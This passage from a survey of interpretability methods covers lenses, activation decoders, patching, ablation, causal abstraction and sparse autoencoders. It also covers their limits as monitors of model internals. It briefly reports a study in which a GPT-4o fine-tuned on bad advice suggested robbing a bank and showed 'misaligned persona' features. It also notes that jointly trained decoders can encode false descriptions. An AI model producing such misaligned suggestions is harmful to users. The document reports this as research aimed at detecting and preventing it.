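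When they did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also tested 50 such two-step questions, using random replacements of the same type. The top answer changed to the correct one for the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some "eight", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

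A harder test applied the same swap to questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. For example, it swapped France for China in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap, especially numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its directions for them may not match the lens's.

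Gurnee and colleagues also checked how much of a concept the lens captures. They built a separate direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, then split this direction into a part made of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the lens directions later.

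In a broader test, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage barely changed, and most next-word predictions in ordinary text stayed the same.

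The damage extended beyond reasoning, with translation, summarisation and trivia recall also falling well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This fits the theory of written steps, because the model doesn't have to keep a written result in its activations.

### When a readout is empty

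A concept can influence a model without appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages whose lines all broke at about the same width. The model broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping values in the forties for values in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

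A concept can also appear in the readout when the current task doesn't use it. In a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model was continuing the text or naming a famous author in that language. Swapping it for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. A concept's absence from the readout is poor evidence that the model lacks the information or the ability.

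Some readouts are empty because of the lens rather than the activation. Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation in the first three passes. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each pass, meaningful concepts appeared from the second pass on.

In ordinary transformers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that a modified lens produces far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers and sometimes finds concepts that the Jacobian lens never does, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

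### The replication on Qwen

Outsiders can't repeat these measurements on Claude, so the invited review tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 passages to compute the lens. The reviewer considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results are mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model reports thinking of | Weak but positive effect |
| Intermediate steps in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos | Replicated |
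| Word associations | Poor scores, which the reviewer attributes to a marking scheme that allowed one right answer |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step result matters most because it is the opposite of what Gurnee and colleagues found in the layers where the intermediate should matter. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy. For a pair such as France and Paris, the model may combine a general direction for "French" with one for "capital city" without taking two steps. That may be right, and the model's weaker ability or experimental mistakes could explain the failures on rhymes and arithmetic. But until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the strongest evidence for unspoken intermediate steps comes from closed models, tested by the company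 that makes them.

The reviewer is enthusiastic overall, and recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses about strange behaviour rather than to confirm them. The reviewer expects many false positives, and doubts some experiments in which researchers suppress words and then let the model write at length. For instance, removing the direction for "fake" may just stop the model from writing "fake", and the missing word then affects the rest of the text.

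Compute is less of an obstacle. The reviewer's team fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four passages and eight high-end graphics processors.

### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so a concept without its own token appears in pieces or not at all. "Blackmail", for example, appears as "black" and "ext" (presumably from "extortion"). But Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and the reviewer's team found that one meaning "what does it mean" tends to appear in the readout when a sentence is ambiguous. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same thing but have no token for it.

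Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use the fragments as clues. Given "black" and the prompt, the model proposes completions such as "black hole". Their method then derives a direction for each candidate from the model's activations on a fixed sentence that mentions it, and ranks the candidates by how well their directions match the original activation. They tested each of five models on 2,400 prompts with a hidden concept of several tokens. The right concept ranked in the top ten in 36.6% of cases on average, or 54.5% when they started from the modified lens for early layers, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method with a fixed list of concepts. The main difficulty was getting the model to propose the right concept. When Gong and colleagues added it to the candidates themselves, it ranked in the top ten in at least 80% of cases for every model.

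Even when a readout contains complete concepts, it doesn't show how they relate to each other. It would include "Alice", "Bob" and "owes" whether Alice owes Bob money or Bob owes Alice. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) reports that the lens picks up what the model would say about who has which role, rather than the model's internal link between each person and their role. This makes the lens less useful for monitoring when a harmless situation and a dangerous one involve the same concepts.

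### Turning activations into sentences

Other methods produce full sentences, which can express such relations. Barez and colleagues describe Patchscopes, which inserts an activation at the question mark in a prompt like "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and lets the model continue the pattern. This needs no training. But the model has never had to process an activation in that position, and Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar word associations can override what the activation contains.

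LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question about it and the correct answer. In one example, the activation comes from a prompt asking for a reply with a sense of triumphant hubris, the question is how the assistant writes its responses, and the answer mentions self-assured victory. After training on enough varied examples, the model can answer new questions about new activations.

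A natural language autoencoder needs no answers written in advance. One model describes the activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this can encourage false descriptions, because two models trained together can learn to use false statements as a code for rebuilding the activation. Their variant, the oracle lens, trains the second model beforehand and keeps it fixed, which should reduce the risk. After rescaling, its descriptions account for only 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations, considerably less than natural language autoencoders recover.

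The injectivity theorem implies that the activation identifies the prompt, so a decoder can also give a convincing answer by reconstructing the text and working out the answer from it, as a person could from reading the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and common in existing decoders.

A basic check is to give another model only the prompt and ask it the same question. If it answers just as well, the decoder's accuracy is no evidence that the decoder learned anything about the original model's processing. Cases where the original model is wrong provide a better test. Suppose it computes 127 × 82 as 10314 instead of 10414, and the decoder is asked what product it computed. A decoder that does its own arithmetic will answer 10414, but one that answers 10314 probably got that number from the activation. Researchers can also replace the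 activation with one from a different prompt, or with random numbers. The decoder's description should change in the first case and shouldn't be confident in the second.

Gong and colleagues' method assigns each concept a direction as well as a name, so they could run a further check. When they swapped one concept's direction for another's, the model's answers shifted towards ones that fit the replacement concept. A decoder that produces only sentences can't be tested this way without a method for converting those sentences back into activations.

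## Testing what the model uses by changing its activations

The information a probe reads from an activation may play no part in the model's output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a language model has one extra neuron. The neuron equals −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but it has no outgoing weights. A probe can read gender from this neuron perfectly, yet the neuron never changes the model's output.

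We test whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing that activation, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped concepts with the Jacobian lens. The methods below work for any component and don't require a lens.

### Patching one head at a time

A standard test case is indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this behaviour with 26 heads in seven classes. Name mover heads, for example, attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and copy it to the output. S-inhibition heads suppress "John", and negative name movers make the right answer less likely.

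Activation patching tests a head by moving its output from one run of the model to another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that it is also known as causal tracing or interchange intervention. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt above and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John".
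3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the one saved from the clean prompt.
4. Score each run by its logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

Suppose the scores are 3.0 for the clean run, −1.0 for the corrupted run and 2.0 for the patched run. The normalised effect is

(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75,

so restoring this one head recovers three quarters of the difference. The researcher then repeats the last two steps for every other head. Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together, and that it can exceed 1 or fall below 0. A negative value can be a real result, because restoring a head that works against the right answer lowers the score.

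### Choosing the corrupted prompt and the score

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what information the test can trace. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the second mention of the giver, as in the example above, and detected only one of GPT-2 small's three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every version of the method detected all three.

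Some researchers add random noise to a name's embedding instead of swapping the name. This avoids having to find a matching name, but it gives the model inputs unlike any in its training. On clean prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. They recommend swapping names where possible.

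They also recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, because a probability can't fall below zero. After the name swap, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so even a very harmful head could lower it by no more than that. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet their detection threshold, but they detected both heads when they used the logit difference.

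A head that raises the logits of all names equally does not change the logit difference. This helps when studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but it means the metric can miss heads that explain why the model answers with a name at all.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution without needing a matched pair of prompts. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that these choices can have very different effects.

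Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. An activation above the midpoint of 3 signals "true", and one below it signals "false". On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, +1 is the normal signal for the statement, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the opposite signal at normal strength.

| Intervention | New value | Signal on the true statement | Signal on the false statement |
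|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling from a true statement | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| Resampling from a false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Here zero ablation makes the neuron signal "false" three times as strongly as normal, whichever statement the model is reading, instead of removing the signal. Zero ablation is therefore safe only if zero is a neutral value for the component.

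Mean ablation works in this example because the average equals the midpoint. In real data the midpoint varies from pair to pair, so the same average can remove the signal for one pair and reverse it for another. Resampling uses values the component takes on real inputs, but it brings in information from the other input, so researchers have to average over many draws.

### Restoring or corrupting

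Patching can also go the other way, by putting a head's corrupted output into the clean run. The two directions can give very different results. Suppose corrupting the head from the earlier example lowers the clean score only from 3.0 to 2.5. That is a change of 0.5 out of a possible 4.0, while restoring the same head in the corrupted run changed the score by 3.0.

If two heads do the same job, restoring one in the corrupted run helps a lot, because neither has the right information there. Corrupting one in the clean run does little harm, because the other still has that information. If the model instead needs both heads at once, corrupting either has a large effect and restoring either has almost none.

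Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the two effects differ by an interaction term:

interaction = clean − restored − (clean with the head corrupted) + corrupted.

With the numbers above, this is 3.0 − 2.0 − 2.5 + (−1.0) = −2.5, the gap between 0.5 and 3.0. The interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and small if the two prompts produce similar activations. When the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, the two methods' rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

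Heads can be ranked by corrupting them one at a time or by restoring them one at a time, and neither ranking is always better. In GPT-2 small, corrupting misses the backup name movers, which take over when the main name movers are disabled. Restoring misses the heads that detect repeated names, because these help only when other heads are also working. Running both tests takes twice as much compute as running one, but a large gap between their results is a sign that a head's importance depends on the rest of the model.

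### The gradient shortcut

Exact patching takes a forward pass for every component, which is too expensive for every neuron in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a single backward pass. If a is the component's activation and δ is the change that the patch would make, the estimate is

effect ≈ (gradient of the score with respect to a) · δ.

The linear estimate assumes that the score changes in proportion to the change in the activation, which is often false for attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 5 higher than the second's. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.993. A patch that makes its attention score 5 lower than the second's reduces the weight to 0.007, a change of −0.99. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a gradient of 0.0066, so the linear estimate is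 only 0.0066 × (−10) = −0.07.

*AtP* (2024) identifies this as one of two ways that attribution patching misses important components. The other is that large positive and negative effects nearly cancel. The paper addresses the first by recomputing the softmax exactly when patching queries and keys.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from curvature in the later parts of the network, not in the patched component. They estimate the error with the next term of the Taylor series, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. They then divide the size of this term by the size of the linear estimate to get a reliability score. A value near 1 or above means the linear estimate may be badly wrong.

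In the softmax example, the extra term is −0.33 and the reliability score is about 5. Adding the term gives −0.39, which is better but still far from −0.99. For large changes like this one, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several smaller steps. With five steps, they reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. A use of the method that takes less compute is to screen every component with gradients, then run exact patching on the high-scoring and unreliable ones.

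### When other components compensate

Ablating a component can have little effect even when the component matters, because other components make up for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for many individual heads in Pythia-1B, though the repair is usually incomplete. Self-repair occurs even for heads in the last layer. One reason is that the final normalisation can scale up what remains after an ablation.

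It may seem as if the model detects the damage and switches on a backup. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. They found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the signal, then weakened that signal in steps and measured how much 81 later units contributed at each step. A backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal became weak enough. Instead, 68 of the units followed a rule close to

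contribution = constant + γ × signal.

For 52 of these, γ was negative, meaning that the units oppose the answer in the undamaged model and oppose it less as the signal weakens. At least part of the apparent repair is therefore existing opposition becoming weaker. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads on the indirect object task followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. However, the evidence for larger models comes from a single task with a one-word answer.

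Removing several components together can expose a backup, but the combined effect isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with outputs from corrupted prompts, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' explanation lowered it by about 4.7. A component may contribute to a task in the undamaged model even if the model can still do the task after that component is ablated.

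### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching a head shows that it matters, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction tests a specific proposal about the computation. It requires an algorithm with named variables and a mapping from each variable to the part of the network's activations that holds it. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations.

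One algorithm for the indirect object task has a single variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The algorithm outputs the other person's name. The mapping might place this variable in one direction of the residual stream at a middle layer.

To test it, the researcher takes the prompt about Mary and John, where John is the giver, and a second prompt, "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", and copies the mapped part of the activation from the second prompt into the first. In the algorithm, this changes the variable from "first" to "second", so the answer becomes "John". If the network had copied the second prompt's answer instead, it would output "Tom". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

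Researchers rarely know the mapping in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it by gradient descent, usually as a rotation of the activation vector that puts the variable into a few chosen coordinates. But training the mapping to score well can produce one that matches the algorithm even when the model doesn't use that algorithm.

### Patches that act through unused pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can change the output even when the model doesn't use that direction. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, but later layers don't use it. The second would make the model produce a plural verb if it were positive, but it is always 0 on normal text.

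A singular prompt gives (−1, 0) and a plural prompt gives (1, 0). If a researcher replaces the singular prompt's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the plural prompt's, the activation becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate is now positive, so the verb becomes plural. This happens because the patch connects the first coordinate, which the model ignores, to a pathway that is normally inactive. The result can wrongly suggest that the model reads the subject's number from the diagonal.

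*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that such patches are necessarily misleading. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarise it, a genuine feature may lie along a direction that only partly affects later layers, so a patch along such a direction can still be faithful. This objection is fair, and it means researchers need other evidence to tell a real feature from a false one.

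Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for clearer cases by combining unrelated features. In Pythia-1B, they learned a mapping that made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so the mapping can't describe how a competent model chooses verbs. The mapping was a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than the usual rotation.

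They then found a more plausible-looking example in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and adding 18 + 11 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Their mapping made such swaps work well. But when they deleted the two dimensions it used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, so the model adds almost as well without them. They acknowledge that the model might compensate for the deletion, which would hide some of its dependence on those dimensions.

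They also checked by moving the activation around the two-dimensional plane and recording the output at each point. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the direction that separates singular from plural subjects can also be the one that changes the verb. For both suspicious mappings, the two directions were perpendicular.

### Mappings that fit almost anything

The problem becomes much worse with nonlinear mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves that task, under four conditions: the possible inputs are countable, different inputs give different activations in every layer, every output is reachable from every layer, and the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.

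The second condition, that each activation identifies its input, is central, and Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem supports it for transformers. If it holds, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, then choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performed.

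The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. With nonlinear mappings, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object task. A high score is therefore evidence of a capability only if the researcher also limits the mapping.

Restricting the mapping to rotations helps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score for linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's real ability during training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But this may be partly because researchers mostly search with linear mappings. The addition example also shows that a linear mapping can mislead.

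Testing on new inputs is a stronger safeguard. The nonlinear mapping scored low when the training and test prompts used different names, which suggests the mapping had learned facts about particular names. As with probes, researchers should also fit the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights and compare the scores.

### What a causal claim should state

All these methods rely on assumptions that a high score can't confirm. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that authors should disclose them whenever they make a causal claim, and set out five requirements:

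1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish cause.
3. List the assumptions it needs in a separate section, with reasons to believe them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption is false.

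They checked ten deliberately chosen papers and found no section of this kind in any of them. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Only one person coded the papers, so these are examples and not an estimate for the whole field.

In a second check, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again found no such section. But they read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could hardly have found one. They also agreed on just 57% of the papers when judging how much the authors had disclosed. The stronger argument for the proposal is that each assumption can fail, as the patching and mapping experiments above show.

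A causal claim about the head with an effect of 0.75 assumes that the logit difference measures the right behaviour and that the patch doesn't act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The researcher could test the assumption about the pathway by checking whether the patched activations resemble ones that occur on normal prompts. A claim that this head and a few others explain the whole behaviour also assumes that no important component is missing, which the researcher could test by ablating the remaining heads together. If the effect fell to 0.2 with a different corrupted prompt, the claim would have to be limited to the kind of information that the original corrupted prompt changed.

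## Choosing the units of analysis: neurons, directions or learned dictionaries

The patching experiments above mostly tested attention heads and neurons, because those are the parts the architecture provides. The model's concepts may not correspond to those parts. If one neuron helps with both French verbs and chess moves, ablating it damages both abilities without showing how the model performs either. Directions that combine many neurons might give a shorter and more accurate explanation, but researchers have to find them first, and the search methods can also produce directions that the model doesn't use.

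A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually assumed to be a direction in activation space. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other explanations. In the simplest, two features lie along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) of a layer with two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are orthogonal and the layer has enough dimensions for both. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would align each axis with one feature.

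### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can occur by training small networks on features they had made up. Each input x is a list of feature values. A value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a shorter vector h and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

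ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Suppose there are five features and h has two dimensions. When the features are common, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When they are equally important and each is present only 5% of the time, it keeps all five and arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81.

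The table gives the readout for each feature before the ReLU, assuming that the directions have length 1 and b is zero.

| Features present, at strength 1 | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, the ReLU removes the negative readouts and leaves two false readouts of 0.31, with a squared error of 2 × 0.31² = 0.19. The total over all five features, each present alone, is 0.95. A network that keeps only two features has a total error of 3, 1 for each feature it drops, so the pentagon is much better. Without the ReLU, the negative readouts would also count and the pentagon's total would be 7.5, which is why linear networks never use superposition. Trained networks do a little better than the table because they learn a slightly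 negative b, which reduces the false readouts further.

The drawback appears in the second row, where features 1 and 3 are present but the strongest readout is for feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is present 5% of the time, two or more occur together in only 2.3% of inputs, so this error is rare. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon is a bad choice.

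Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes evidence that token vectors overlap in the output layers of models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The researchers use this overlap to explain why larger models perform better. But the vectors have to overlap, because tens of thousands of tokens can't all have perpendicular directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions, and this doesn't show whether neurons in the MLP layers mix unrelated concepts.

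### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are in superposition, a researcher would like to recover their directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by learning a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions. For an activation x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e), and then x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The vector f holds one number per dictionary entry, and each column of W_d is the direction for one entry. Training minimises

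‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f),

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activation while using few entries. In practice researchers also fix the length of the columns of W_d, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making f smaller and the columns longer.

On the pentagon, a dictionary with five entries should recover the five directions, but it can't always identify which features are present. When features 1 and 3 are both present, h is 0.62 times the direction for feature 2. The autoencoder can rebuild h from entry 2 at 0.62 or from entries 1 and 3 at 1 each, and the penalty is smaller for entry 2 alone, even though feature 2 is absent. Overlaps between directions can be much smaller in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this error should happen less often in a language model.

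The researcher has to choose the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty λ. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary with 4,096 entries. A larger dictionary usually rebuilds the activations better, but its entries cover narrower concepts. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active for each token, which makes them easier to read but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries, so the researcher chooses k instead of λ. No setting is known to produce a dictionary that contains the model's own concepts.

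Researchers often check a dictionary by replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measuring the loss. Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstructed activations and 8.0 with the activations set to zero. The dictionary then recovers (8.0 − 3.2) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 96% of the loss. This percentage can overstate the dictionary's quality because setting the activations to zero is a very weak baseline. A rise of 0.2 in the loss could make a large model perform like a much smaller one.

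A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input to an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output, so the first term of its loss is ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². Because it stands in for a step of computation rather than describing what an activation contains, researchers can trace which entries in one layer contribute to which entries in a later one to build attribution graphs. The danger is that a transcoder can learn to produce the right output in a different way from the MLP.

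### How dictionaries go wrong

Some entries are dead, meaning they never activate. They are easy to find by counting activations over a large sample of text, but they can make up much of a dictionary. In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 65% of the entries never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Researchers see feature splitting when they train dictionaries of several sizes. A small dictionary might have one entry for mathematical text, while a larger one has separate entries for algebra, geometry and proofs. Neither dictionary is wrong, so we can't infer how many concepts the model has from the number of entries.

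Absorption is harder to spot. Suppose one entry is active on words that start with S, and another is active on the word "short". The autoencoder can represent "short" with one active entry instead of two by building the "starts with S" direction into the entry for "short". The first entry is then active on most S-words but not on "short". A researcher who reads only the texts where an entry is active will never see these misses, so the test is to collect cases where the entry should be active and count how often it isn't.

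Dictionaries also depend on the random seed used in training. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that 30% of the entries were shared. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* likewise reports that teams mapping the same model got different results. An entry that appears in one run out of five may still describe something real, but it can't be the basic unit the model is made of.

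Sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can get aggregate interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. One possible reason is that text is itself made of sparse, recognisable things such as particular words, and random layers largely preserve that structure. Some dictionary entries from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual average scores can't separate them from entries that mostly describe the text. A dictionary therefore needs the same random-weights baseline as a probe.

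For questions about capability limits, a dictionary's omissions matter most. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the 34-million-entry dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a skill, as is an empty lens readout.

### Dictionaries against simple probes

If learned dictionaries find the model's own concepts, they should help with practical tasks such as detecting a harmful request. In 2025 several groups compared them with much simpler methods, and the dictionaries mostly performed worse.

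*Methodological disaster zone* recounts that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations and for steering a model's output towards them. For detection, one of those baselines is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

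Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on both familiar kinds of request and kinds missing from the training examples. Linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect on both. A probe limited to one dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 entries did well on the familiar kinds but distinctly worse on the new ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared dictionary probes with ordinary probes across 113 datasets, including under conditions that might favour dictionaries, such as scarce data or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for dictionaries.

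These tests all start with labelled concepts, which suits probes. The case for dictionaries is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) studied GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the fine-tuned model's first suggestion was to rob a bank. A sparse autoencoder revealed a set of "misaligned persona" features that were more active in such models. Strengthening one of these features made the behaviour worse, and weakening it made the behaviour better. Once the feature's direction is known, a plain probe may be enough to monitor it.

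Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as ones built from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made the verb agree with its subject. If neurons already work this well, researchers need a stronger reason to train a sparse autoencoder to replace them.

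### The claim that most neurons have one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the evidence against using neurons as units of analysis.

Part of that evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape common to both. Any two images usually share something, so this explanation could have been made up after the fact, but it also fits other images. The neuron fires for fox faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars,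 as Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new model's last layer were. So at least in InceptionV1, something other than a shortage of neurons made the original ones hard to interpret.

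Neurons in language models may pick up apparently unrelated meanings because each new meaning builds on the previous one, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes, fired on "pr" but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When decoded and translated, these also involved "pr" words.

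The main estimate for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts poles rather than neurons. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second value, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is a pole. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers are not precise and that they depend on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing.

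### Why 1.7% and 70% can't be compared directly

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning.

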